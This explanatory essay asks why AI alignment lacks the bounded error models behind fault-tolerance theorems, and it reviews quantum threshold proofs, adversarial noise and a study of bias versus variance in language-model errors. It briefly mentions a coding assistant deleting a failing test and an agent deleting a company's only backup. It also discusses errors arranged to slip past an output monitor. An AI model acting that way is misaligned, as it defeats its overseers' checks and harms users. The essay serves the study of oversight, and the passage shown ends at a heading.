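# Why AI alignment has no counterpart to the bounded noise model behind fault-tolerance theorems

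## What does a fault-tolerance theorem assume about errors?

A fault-tolerant system keeps working correctly when some of its parts fail. A fault-tolerance theorem proves that a system of any size can be made as reliable as its builder wants, even though its parts sometimes fail. The subject goes back to John von Neumann's lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). Its best-known modern result, the quantum threshold theorem, is a main reason physicists expect large quantum computers to work.

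AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. A system is misaligned if it does, or tries to do, something else, such as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Much of the worry about misalignment concerns optimizers, which are processes or systems that search for outcomes that score high on some objective. Training a model is optimization because it adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs score well. A trained model that plans how to reach a goal is also an optimizer.

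Quantum computers are built from components that sometimes fail, and the threshold theorem shows that they can still compute reliably if the errors meet certain conditions. Nobody can yet train AI systems that never misbehave, and alignment has no comparable theorem. Fault-tolerance proofs all start from an error model, which states precisely which errors may occur, how often and in what combinations. Alignment has no accepted error model. Following a fault-tolerance proof to the step that uses the error model shows how much the result depends on it.

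### Three copies and a vote

Take a device that answers yes-or-no questions and gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. Put the same question to three copies and accept the answer that at least two of them give. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability $3e^2(1-e)$, or if all three err, which has probability $e^3$. Together that makes

$$3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

For $e = 0.01$ the result is 0.000298, so two extra copies make the answer about 34 times more reliable. Three such trios can then vote, each acting as a single device with error rate 0.000298, and the formula gives an error rate of about 2.7 in ten million for the nine copies. With 27 copies the rate is about 2 in ten trillion. Voting helps whenever $e$ is below one half, and it helps a great deal when $e$ is small, because each round roughly squares the error rate.

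The squaring comes from multiplying $e$ by $e$, which is valid only if one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead that, with probability 0.001, a power cut, a shared design flaw or a misprint in the question makes all the copies fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the other 99.9% of cases, the copies fail independently as before.

| Copies | Failure rate, independent errors only | Failure rate with the common cause |
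|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01099 |
| 3 | 0.000298 | 0.001298 |
| 9 | 0.00000027 | 0.0010003 |
| 27 | 0.0000000000002 | 0.0010000 |

The last column never falls below 0.001, however many copies are used. The first three copies lower it considerably, the next six barely lower it, and any more are useless. Tests on single copies would give little warning of this, since they would show an error rate of 1.1% instead of 1%. Whether a scheme keeps improving as copies are added depends on how their failures coincide, which testing one copy at a time can't measure.

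### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The arithmetic so far has a perfect vote counter. Von Neumann gave that up. In his lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, every component of the machine misfires with the same probability $\varepsilon$, and that includes the "majority organ" that takes the vote. If each of its three input lines is wrong with probability at most $e$, the output is wrong with probability at most

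$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3e^2 - 2e^3).$$

He assumed for this formula that the errors on the three lines are independent, and that all three lines would carry the same signal in a machine that works properly. Without these assumptions, the only bound he could offer was $\varepsilon + 3e$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $e = 0.01$, the formula for independent errors gives about 0.0013, an improvement on 0.01. The general bound gives 0.031, which is worse than having no vote, and this bound grows with each further step of the computation.

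Under the favourable conditions, repeated voting settles at an error rate of roughly $\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, the error rate drifts towards one half however good the inputs were. This is a threshold in the modern sense, a fixed component error rate at which correction stops working. Because the favourable conditions cannot hold everywhere in a real network, von Neumann's full construction needed $\varepsilon$ below 0.0073. In that construction, a component error rate of 0.41% gives an error rate of 2% for the whole machine. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, later found the exact limit for formulas built from gates with an odd number of inputs.

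Two difficulties in these lectures return in every later version of the theory. The first is that a single component delivers the final answer, and the machine cannot be more reliable than that component. Von Neumann addressed this by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines, about 20,000 in the cases that interested him, and reading a large majority of the bundle as the answer. The second difficulty is the number of components, which bundles also kept within reason. Plain triplication triples that number for each step of the computation, so 160 steps would take about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many components, somewhat more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

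The other difficulty is keeping the errors independent. When a majority organ's output splits into three lines, the three always agree, right or wrong, so a later vote among them is worthless. Von Neumann therefore scrambled the lines between rounds of voting. He warned that without this step, a circuit with feedback can reach a state where "the machine remembers its mistakes". He also called it unrealistic to assume that $\varepsilon$ is constant regardless of the time and the previous inputs, but he did not carry out the more realistic calculation.

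### Codes inside codes

Quantum computers store information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Spencer, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance*, put the error rate of today's hardware between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand per operation, while useful large computations may need one in a billion or better. According to the quantum threshold theorem, this gap can be closed without perfect hardware. As *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) states it, a noisy circuit can carry out a computation of size $N$ with high accuracy if the probability of error at each location is below a fixed value greater than zero. A location is one elementary operation at one moment: a gate, a preparation, a measurement, or a qubit waiting. Because the value is fixed, longer computations don't require more reliable parts.

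*Quantum Accuracy Threshold for Concatenated Distance-3 Codes*, by Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, gives a proof whose outline can be followed without quantum mechanics. The proof starts with an error-correcting code that spreads one logical qubit over several physical qubits, seven in a common example, so that a correction step can detect and undo damage to any one of them. It then replaces each operation of the ideal circuit with a block of noisy operations, made up of the encoded operation and a round of error correction before and after it. The correction operations are as noisy as the rest. The block is laid out so that a single fault leaves at most one damaged qubit in each group of physical qubits, which the next round of correction repairs. A block therefore fails only if at least two faults occur inside it.

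Let $A$ be the number of pairs of places in the largest block. For each pair, the probability that both places fail is at most $e^2$, so the probability that the block fails is at most the sum over all pairs, $Ae^2$. This bound is smaller than $e$ exactly when $e < 1/A$, so the encoded operation is more reliable than the bare one when $e$ is below the threshold $1/A$.

The rest is repetition. A block behaves like a single operation with a lower error rate, so one can build a larger block out of blocks, a code inside a code, and then a still larger one. Writing $e_k$ for the failure rate after $k$ levels and $e_0$ for $1/A$,

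$$e_k \le A\,e_{k-1}^2, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad e_k \le e_0\left(\frac{e}{e_0}\right)^{2^k}.$$

Suppose that a block has about 140 places, which makes roughly 10,000 pairs and a threshold of $10^{-4}$. If the hardware's error rate is a tenth of the threshold, $e = 10^{-5}$, one level of coding reduces the failure rate to at most $10^{-6}$, two levels to $10^{-8}$, three to $10^{-12}$ and four to $10^{-20}$. With four levels, a computation of a trillion operations would fail with probability at most one in a hundred million. If the error rate is instead twice the threshold, the bound rises with each level, from $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $4 \times 10^{-4}$, then 0.0016, then 0.026, because each level adds more opportunities for failure than it removes.

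The overhead is moderate. The number of operations grows by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the computation's length, because the exponent $2^k$ means that a few levels are enough. Aliferis and colleagues improved on the crude threshold of $1/A$ by using a computer to find which pairs of places can actually cause a failure and counting only those. This gave a proven lower bound of $2.73 \times 10^{-5}$. Estimates for particular designs are far higher. Spencer and colleagues give between 0.1% and 1% for the surface code, a widely studied scheme.

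The theorem also has conditions unrelated to the pattern of errors. *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem* (Aliferis, 2007) lists an endless supply of fresh qubits, to remove the disorder that noise creates, and the ability to operate on many qubits at once. Von Neumann's problem with the last component also arises here, because if a noisy circuit has to decode the answer into a single bit, the final error cannot fall much below the error rate of one component. The proof by Aliferis and colleagues therefore assumes either that classical computation is reliable or that the final answer stays in a protected, encoded form.

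### The line where the noise assumption enters

The proof has two parts. The first shows that if faults are sparse enough inside every block, the circuit gives the right answers, which Aliferis and colleagues summarise as "good implies correct". This part uses no probabilities. It depends only on where faults occur in the circuit, so it holds whatever the faulty operations do, even if they act in concert through a shared memory. The second part shows that dense patterns of faults are rare. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, which gives an early version of the theorem, similarly separates sparse fault patterns from non-sparse ones, which become negligible below the threshold.

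Only the second half uses the error model, and it does so once, to show that the probability of both places in any given pair failing is at most $e^2$. Without that step, the bound $Ae^2$ no longer follows, and neither do the threshold and the results that depend on it.

At higher levels the same condition must hold for larger sets. A level-two block fails only if two level-one blocks fail, which takes at least four faults, and a level-$k$ block takes at least $2^k$. There are at most $A^{2^k - 1}$ dangerous sets of that size. If each occurs with probability at most $e^{2^k}$, multiplying the two gives exactly the bound in the recursion. Four levels of coding thus require that the sixteen places in such a set all fail together with probability at most $e^{16}$, which is $10^{-80}$ for $e = 10^{-5}$. No experiment could check such a number directly, so it has to come from an understanding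 of the physics.

Full independence would supply the bound, but the proof does not need full independence. It needs only the bound, and specialists have made the bound itself into an error model. Under local stochastic noise, for every set of $r$ places,

$$\Pr[\text{all } r \text{ places are faulty}] \le p^r.$$

Spencer and colleagues point out that this definition allows arbitrary correlations among faults as long as large correlated sets are exponentially rare. For instance, two places that fail only together, with probability $p^2$, are perfectly correlated but still satisfy the definition. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (2025) uses a finer version that gives each place its own rate and bounds the probability that a whole set fails by the product of the rates in it. This suits hardware whose measurements are noisier than its gates.

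The common cause from the voting example shows what the definition excludes. It makes all nine copies fail together with probability 0.001, so $p^9$ must be at least 0.001, which means $p$ must be at least 0.46. With a hundred copies, $p$ must be at least 0.93. Each copy still fails only 1.1% of the time, but the noise strength used in the proof, $p$, rises with every copy added.

### Rare, local, weakly correlated, indifferent

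Informal descriptions of "random noise" tend not to distinguish four properties: the errors are rare, local, weakly correlated, and not adapted to the correction procedure. The proof uses each property at a different point, and a system can have some without the others.

The theorem requires errors to be rare, meaning that the error rate at a single place must be below a constant threshold that does not depend on the size of the computation, as Aliferis stresses. A rate of one in a million does not help if it rises as the machine grows, because the rate in a large enough machine would then exceed the threshold.

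Locality means that a faulty gate may do anything to the qubits it acts on but does not disturb any others. Aliferis counts the failure of a two-qubit gate as one fault with probability $p$, even if it ruins both qubits, rather than as two faults with probability $p^2$. If the two qubits are not interacting at that moment, simultaneous damage to both must be as rare as $p^2$. Damage can still spread later, since a working gate may copy an error from one of its qubits to the other. Designers therefore connect each qubit in a block only to the matching qubit in another block, so that one error becomes at most one error in each block, provided the original fault was local.

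The exponent $r$ expresses the assumption that errors are only weakly correlated. This is much stronger than assuming that errors are rare, and it applies even to sets far larger than anyone could observe failing. Errors in the common-cause example are rare, about one in a hundred, and violate the assumption only because they are too strongly correlated.

Indifference to the correction procedure is the least visible of the four, because the definition of local stochastic noise has no separate clause for it. Instead, the bound must hold for the whole running circuit, with its correcting machinery, and for every set of places, including the most damaging sets. *Composable Quantum Fault-Tolerance* (2025) presents the model as an adversary who acts freely on a set of faulty places, where the set is random and obeys the bound. The proof already allows for an adversary who knows the code perfectly,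 but that adversary cannot make faults hit the most damaging sets more often than the bound permits.

An adversary who chooses which places fail together can break a circuit far more often than independent faults with the same failure rate per place. Imagine a circuit with a million places, grouped into 500,000 pairs, where a block breaks if both places in one of its pairs fail. In one run out of a thousand, the adversary picks a pair at random and makes both places fail. Any single place then fails with probability two in a billion, more than ten thousand times below the proven threshold of $2.73 \times 10^{-5}$. Independent faults at that rate would make both places in some pair fail in only about two runs in a trillion, compared with one in a thousand for the adversary.

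The local stochastic noise model reflects this difference. For the bound to hold on the pairs, $p^2$ must be at least two in a billion, so $p$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is above the proven threshold. A second level of coding would defeat an adversary who kept striking pairs. But an adversary who knew about the second level would strike four places at a time, which raises $p$ to about 0.008 with the same total probability of 0.001. An adaptive error is one whose place or form depends on the checks meant to catch it. A low failure rate for single parts gives no protection against adaptive errors, since they can be exceedingly rare and still fall where they do most harm. Some theorems allow considerable correlation and adversarial choice, but each replaces the limit it gives up with another.

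### What an alignment counterpart would have to state

With the pieces laid out, one can write down roughly what a threshold theorem for alignment would look like:

> Suppose an AI system consists of parts, each part errs with probability at most $p$, and any given set of $r$ parts all err with probability at most $p^r$. Then there is a fixed threshold $p_0 > 0$ and a method of composing the parts such that, whenever $p < p_0$, a system of any size does what its developers and users intend, except with a probability that they can make as small as they like with moderate overhead.

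Four words in this statement need a meaning: part, error, threshold and composition.

"Part" is the easiest term to define. A part could be a single answer from a model, one step in a long task, one running copy of a model, or one act of review. Any of these would work as a convention, but the choice matters. A hundred copies of the same trained model share every flaw that training left in them, so for those flaws they are more like one place in a circuit than a hundred.

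Alignment has no general definition of "error." In a circuit, the ideal gate is a known mathematical operation, and a fault is any departure from it. In alignment, the corresponding standard is what the developers and users intend, and for most tasks of interest nobody has written that down precisely enough to check an action against it. Narrow tasks do have a standard to check against, such as the correct sum or a program's tests. But a program can pass its tests and still do something its users would never have agreed to, and a fault-tolerance theorem for alignment would have to cover that case.

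Even with a standard for what counts as an error, it would not be obvious that AI errors fit the theorem's assumptions. The quantum proof can treat the mildest and most destructive faults alike because both stay within one place until the next round of correction. An AI agent that deletes a company's only backup has also committed one error in one step, but no later round of correction can undo it.

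A threshold for alignment can be defined, but it has no value. In the quantum proof, the threshold is one divided by the number of harmful pairs, and Aliferis and colleagues could count those pairs by computer because their blocks are finite, fully specified circuits. An alignment threshold would need a similar inventory of the combinations of errors that bring a system down. It would also need a statement of the inputs over which the rate $p$ applies, because a part that errs once in a million ordinary requests might err every time on some unusual one.

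"Composition" covers both the method of assembly and the guarantee that goes with it, the counterpart of "good implies correct". In the quantum case, a block at level four faces the same test as a single gate: decode its output and see whether the ideal operation took place. Because the test is the same, the argument can proceed from one level to the next. No such common test exists for one AI agent answering a question and a hundred agents working on a research project. Each answer might be what the person asking it wanted while the project as a whole goes in a direction nobody intended, and there is no agreed rule for deducing whether the project is going as intended from judgements of the individual answers. Such a rule would have to define which large-scale outcomes count as errors, so the gap in the definition of "error" recurs at every level of the construction.

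## How much correlation and adversarial choice can such theorems tolerate?

Threshold theorems can tolerate more than independent, benign noise, contrary to a common claim. This matters for the comparison with AI systems, whose errors may be neither independent nor benign. In the proof by Aliferis and colleagues, faults occur at random locations, but an adversary may choose what each faulty gate does to its qubits. The proven threshold of $2.73 \times 10^{-5}$ holds against this adversary, and later work raised it to $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$.

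Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Accuracy Threshold for Postselected Quantum Computation*, give a practical reason for including an adversary. Even if the physical faults are independent, the failures of neighbouring blocks are not, because damage left over from one block can reach the next. These block failures are the faults at the next level of coding, so an assumption of independence would fail after one level. If the proof allows the worst correlations from the start, later levels cannot make them worse, and the same analysis works at each level. Including the adversary hardly lowers the threshold they can prove for error correction.

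### Noise with memory and long reach

Early proofs also assumed that the environment has no memory, so the noise in one gate does not depend on what happened in earlier ones. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (Staudt, 2011) credits Terhal and Burkard with the first threshold for noise with memory, and Aliferis and his co-authors with improving on it. Both results still required that two qubits disturb each other directly only while a gate acts on them.

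Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, dropped that requirement. In their model, every pair of qubits interacts with each other and with the environment all the time, and the environment can store information indefinitely. Write $\|H_{ij}\|$ for the strength of the unwanted interaction on qubits $i$ and $j$, and $t_0$ for the duration of a gate. Reliable computation is possible if, for every qubit $i$,

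$$\sum_j \|H_{ij}\|\, t_0 < \eta_0,$$

where $\eta_0$ is a constant greater than zero. The sum has to stay below this constant however large the machine grows. In $D$ dimensions, the number of qubits at distance $r$ from a given qubit grows as $r^{D-1}$, so the sum stays finite if the interaction falls off faster than $1/r^D$. On a flat chip, an interaction that falls off as $1/r^3$ satisfies the condition if it is weak enough. One that falls off as $1/r^2$ does not, because the sum keeps growing with the size of the chip.

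This generality greatly lowers the threshold that the theorem can guarantee. A single interaction can damage two qubits at once, so the strength of a double fault is of order $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the largest value of the sum for any qubit. The proof therefore treats the noise as local noise of strength roughly $\sqrt{\eta}$, which turns a threshold of about $10^{-5}$ for local noise into one of about $10^{-10}$ for $\eta$. Aharonov and colleagues call this discouraging but probably much too pessimistic, partly because their analysis assumes that all the harmful fault patterns reinforce one another, as waves do when their peaks coincide.

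A qubit with a permanent manufacturing defect fails at every time step. Under local stochastic noise, a thousand failures in a row must have probability at most $p^{1000}$, but a permanent defect makes them far more likely. Bombín (2016), in *Resilience to time-correlated noise in quantum computation*, therefore applies the bound only to sets of places within the same time step and allows any form of correlation between time steps.

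The usual schemes fail under such noise because they repeat each error-detecting measurement several times to guard against a false reading. Repetition doesn't help if the measurement is wrong in the same way every time. Bombín uses codes in which a localised measurement mistake causes only localised damage, so a single round is enough. He proves a threshold for storing quantum information in certain three-dimensional codes and sees no difficulty in extending it to computation, but he argues that two-dimensional codes lack this resilience. Allowing arbitrary correlation in time again makes the bound on combined noise much weaker. Two successive time steps with noise of strength $10^{-4}$ combine to at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ if they are independent, but the bound rises to 0.02 if they are correlated.

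### Discarding runs that show an error

Detecting an error is easier than correcting it. Emanuel Knill proposed preparing the auxiliary qubits that a computation needs, testing them, and starting again whenever a test finds an error, a method called postselection. Aliferis and colleagues proved a threshold of $1.04 \times 10^{-3}$ for such a scheme, about five and a half times the best proven value for error correction at the time. Their proof covers independent noise but not the strongly correlated adversarial noise that the error-correction theorems allow. The difference between the two thresholds does not show how much adversarial noise lowers the threshold, because detection also needs smaller codes and simpler circuits, which raise the threshold by themselves.

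They also show how an adversary would defeat postselection. Suppose that faults occur at random with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $L$ places, and that the adversary decides what each fault does, which includes doing nothing. The adversary picks two places, A and B, where a pair of faults can cause an error that no test detects. Whenever chance makes both places faulty, the adversary uses them and turns off every other fault, so the run passes. In any other run with at least one fault, the adversary uses a single fault to set off a test, and the run is discarded. The only other runs that pass are those with no faults at all, which have probability $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. Among the runs that pass, the proportion with a hidden error is therefore

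$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon^2 + (1-\varepsilon)^L}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to about three in a million for a circuit of 1,000 places, 2% for 10,000 places and 55% for 14,000. The adversary achieves this without adding any faults, by turning some off and so deciding which runs survive. Further levels of coding do not help. With error correction, the size of circuit that can run reliably grows as $\varepsilon^{-2^k}$ for $k$ levels, but with postselection against this adversary it stays close to $1/\varepsilon$ at every level.

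The postselection theorem rules out the attack by limiting communication. It assumes a separate adversary at each faulty place, with unlimited memory and the ability to exchange messages with adversaries nearby. No message can pass through two working gates in a row, so the adversaries cannot coordinate across the whole circuit. The attack does not depend on quantum mechanics. An AI developer who discards every output that a monitor flags is also postselecting, and needs some reason to think that the errors are not arranged to evade the monitor.

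### Kalai's objection

The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that real devices satisfy the assumptions of the threshold theorem, though he does not dispute the theorem itself. Kalai (2009), in *Quantum Computers*, points out that in all the noise models known to permit fault tolerance, the errors on almost every pair of qubits are nearly independent. He conjectures that any noisy quantum computer in a highly entangled state, one in which the qubits are strongly linked, will instead suffer from "error synchronization". This is noise that damages few qubits on average but has a substantial chance of damaging a large fraction of them at once.

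If Kalai is right, error correction defeats itself, because the codes spread information over highly entangled qubits, and those are the states in which errors would synchronise. He proposes that new errors resemble errors that have already spread through the preceding gates, so the noise depends on the computation being run. He adds that in systems without fault tolerance, this noise would be almost impossible to tell apart from ordinary noise, so the success of the standard models there would not count against his proposal. Kalai himself describes some of these ideas as "provocative and speculative", and Staudt lists them among the more speculative objections. Staudt also reports that Ben-Aroya and Ta-Shma proved that no quantum code can perfectly correct certain errors that depend on the state of the qubits, although codes can correct some of them approximately.

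John Preskill, a physicist who co-wrote several of the threshold proofs, replied with a theorem in *Sufficient Condition on Noise Correlations for Scalable Quantum Computing* (Preskill, 2012) that allows noise to act on any number of qubits at once. Under this theorem, arbitrarily long computations are possible if the total strength of the noise terms that act on a given qubit together with $k-1$ others is at most $\alpha^k$, with $\alpha$ below about $10^{-5}$. Preskill invited skeptics to explain why no engineer could ever build a device that meets this condition, and to give an account of nature that permits classical computing but forbids quantum computing.

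This is a strong reply to the claim that correlations as such are fatal, but it does not show that real devices meet the condition. The terms for large $k$, like the joint failure rates in the basic threshold proof, are far too small to measure. Preskill did derive a testable prediction. Some critics object to the threshold proofs' assumption about the frequencies at which the environment fluctuates, and he argued that if the objection is right, improvements in quantum gates may soon run into a barrier. The evidence so far goes against an early barrier, since Spencer and colleagues report early demonstrations in which error correction suppresses errors as the theory predicts below threshold. Those machines are small, though, and Kalai's conjecture is mainly about large entangled systems.

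### Bursts of errors in real devices

Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, looked for correlated errors in one of Google's Willow processors. They measured 60 qubits in five-microsecond cycles and found 101 bursts of errors in two hours of data, or one every 71 seconds on average. The bursts come from ionizing radiation. When a particle strikes the chip, its energy spreads through the material and shifts the frequencies of many qubits together for about a millisecond, which is about a thousand rounds of error correction.

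At that rate, bursts are under way only about 0.0014% of the time, so they would barely show in average error rates. If each burst made all 60 qubits fail, the noise strength $p$ in the definition of local stochastic noise would have to be at least 0.83. Real bursts are less severe, and they affect some qubits more than others. But Kurilovich and colleagues note that bursts which hit a large fraction of the qubits set a minimum error rate for the encoded information, which adding qubits does not lower.

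These are the kind of correlated errors that Kalai warned of, but they do not support his explanation. The team prepared and measured each qubit separately in the monitoring experiment, so the bursts did not need entanglement. Hardware changes also weaken the bursts. In earlier chips, radiation made qubits lose energy for about 25 milliseconds. The Willow chip has barriers inside its qubits that cut this to about 10 microseconds. Kalai quotes Preskill's 1996 remark that suitable machine architecture can suppress correlated errors, and here it largely has. The remaining errors are mostly the frequency shifts, which earlier experiments missed because they tracked only energy loss.

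Bursts are still an open engineering problem. Kim (2026), in *Circuit-aware protection against burst errors in lattice surgery*, simulated an operation on encoded qubits and compared ways of choosing which qubits to shield from radiation. In the smaller of two codes, choosing them based on the circuit's measurements reduced the extra risk from bursts by 38% compared with choosing them by position alone. The larger code showed no clear difference, and the simulated noise has not been calibrated to a real device. Kim also considered a correction procedure that estimates when a burst is under way and adjusts to it. This helps during bursts, but false alarms cause errors in quiet periods. The procedure would do more good than harm only if bursts struck more than about 4% of operations. Measured rates are far lower, although the estimate of the false-alarm rate is quite uncertain.

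### Random and adversarial errors in classical systems

Classical coding theory gives a cleaner measure of what an adversary costs, because it has a random and an adversarial version of the same problem. A sender encodes a message as a long string of bits, and some fraction $p$ of them arrive flipped. In the model that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, each bit flips independently with probability $p$. The best codes can then carry

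$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

message bits per transmitted bit. This rate is positive for every $p$ below 1/2. At $p = 0.3$ it is about 0.12, so each message bit takes between eight and nine transmitted bits.

The worst-case model, which goes back to Richard Hamming's work of 1950, lets an adversary who knows the code and the message choose which bits to flip. If the adversary may flip up to 30% of the bits, no code of any length can reliably distinguish even five messages. When the five encoded messages are written one above the other, the zeros and ones in each column split at most two against three, so at most six of the ten pairs of messages differ there. Averaged over all columns, the pairs differ in at most 60% of their bits, so at least one pair differs in 60% or less. The adversary can flip half of the bits where those two differ, at most 30% of the total,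 and produce a string midway between them, so the receiver cannot tell which of the two was sent.

With more messages, the share of pairs that can differ in a column falls from 60% towards one half. Once there are enough messages, an adversary who can flip a quarter of the bits can always make the receiver confuse some pair. Binary codes that let the receiver identify the message with certainty therefore have a positive rate only for $p$ below 1/4. Replacing random flips with the same fraction of adversarial flips halves the tolerable error rate.

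Much of the adversary's advantage comes from knowing which flips will do the most damage. Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret random reordering of the bits and a secret random string that disguises their values. The adversary can still flip 30% of the bits but cannot target the most damaging ones. As long as the reordering and the string stay secret, the flips act like random noise and the limit returns to 1/2.

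Distributed computing also has an adversarial limit, measured in machines instead of bits. In the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. Up to $f$ of the participants are traitors, who can tell different people different things.

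Three participants cannot reliably agree if even one is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. If the other lieutenant is lying, the first has to attack, because the commander is loyal. If instead the commander is the traitor and sent the two different orders, the first lieutenant sees the same messages and still attacks, while the second, by the same reasoning, retreats. A third lieutenant solves the problem, since each of the three can then take the majority of three reports. In general, agreement needs at least $3f + 1$ participants for $f$ traitors. A simple vote needs $f$ fewer participants, or $2f + 1$, if the voters are guaranteed to receive the same question and a reliable counter adds up their answers.

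### Where the error budgets come from

Each of these results tolerates an adversary only within an error budget, a limit fixed in advance on how much the adversary or the noise may corrupt. The budget may limit the probability of joint faults, the strength of interactions, the fraction of flipped bits or the number of traitors. Each theorem establishes what can be done within its budget, but the reason to believe the budget will hold has to come from outside the theorem.

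For quantum computers, the limit on correlated errors comes mainly from physical locality. Distant qubits interact weakly, and engineers can measure how weakly, move the qubits further apart and rely on well-tested theory for the cases they can't measure. Radiation can still break this limit, because a particle from outside can disturb many qubits at once even when they interact as weakly as the designers intended.

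Other fault budgets assume that certain computations are hard. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, a traitor can't misreport what the commander said. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor, and larger groups can tolerate any number. But nobody has proved that the signature schemes in use are hard to forge, and a large quantum computer would break several of them.

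Running the machines separately is the usual way to limit the number of traitors. If different organisations run them, in different places and with different software, an attacker has to break into them one at a time, and a bug in one program doesn't affect machines running another. Each kind of separation protects only against certain causes of failure, so if all the machines run the same program, one bug can push the number of traitors over the limit even if different organisations run them.

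None of these sources gives a limit on faults that applies directly to alignment. Physical distance does not make two errors independent if they come from the same training run. Cryptography can stop an AI system from forging a signature, but it does not limit how often the system signs something harmful. A power cut is unlikely to stop machines in several countries at once, but a question that misleads a model may mislead it on all of them.

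## Do the errors of current AI systems behave like noise?

No physical law limits the errors of AI systems, but researchers can measure how those errors behave. When someone asks a language model the same question more than once, some of its mistakes behave like noise, appearing in one answer and not in another. Repetition can remove these mistakes, but it can't remove systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of question however often someone asks.

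### Scattered errors and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is. The team, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, generally put each question to the same model at least 30 times and compared the average answer with the correct one. The distance between the two is the bias, and the scatter of single answers around the average is the variance. With a suitable measure of distance,

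$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

They call the variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". For a set of questions $q_i$ it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors on every attempt, and a value of 1 means that its errors are entirely random variation around a correct average. Statisticians usually apply this split to a model they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and varied only the random choices made while generating text and, on some tests, the worked examples that preceded the question.

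If three models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly, each has an average error of 0.8 under the Brier score. This score, one of the distance measures in the study, is 2 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Variance share | Accuracy after many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right 60% of the time on every question, otherwise a random wrong option | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% | 100% |
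| B: always right on 60% of questions, always the same wrong option on the rest | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| C: always right on a third of questions; on the rest, right 40% of the time and otherwise one tempting wrong option | 0.48 | 0.32 | 40% | 33% |

Averaging $E$ answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, so it greatly reduces model A's error but does not reduce model B's. Voting makes model C worse, even though much of its error is variance, because its most common answer to the harder questions is wrong.

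The definition of local stochastic noise also separates the three models. If each repetition counts as a place, the definition requires the probability of $r$ wrong answers in a row to be at most $p^r$. Model A meets this condition with $p = 0.4$ and model C with $p = 0.6$. No value below 1 works for model B, because its probability of $r$ wrong answers in a row is 0.4 for every $r$. In general, the smallest $p$ that works for every number of repetitions is the error rate on the question with the highest error rate, which may be far above the average.

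There is good reason to expect the scattered errors to be independent between runs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a random number generator makes the choice, so two runs with separate random numbers share only the model and the prompt. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether groups of questions tend to be answered right or wrong together. Independently drawn answers from one model showed no detectable pattern of this kind, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples. This evidence covers only separate runs. Within a run, a model reads its own earlier output, so a mistake at step 3 can cause another at step 30.

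### What the Hot Mess study found

Measuring bias requires tasks with a known target, so Hägele and colleagues used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software, checked by automated tests). They added safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family.

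On all these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer attempts had a substantially higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger reasoning budgets had a weaker, opposite effect, slightly lowering the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

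Model size had no single effect on how consistent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models did better at every level of difficulty. As size increased, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer stepping towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it steadily.

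Hägele and colleagues also tested repetition directly, drawing 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaging them in groups of size $E$, up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias stayed the same, as the theory predicts. This works for exam questions because they can be asked again. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't return to the earlier state, and the team calls the method impractical for such tasks.

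They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### From exam questions to misalignment

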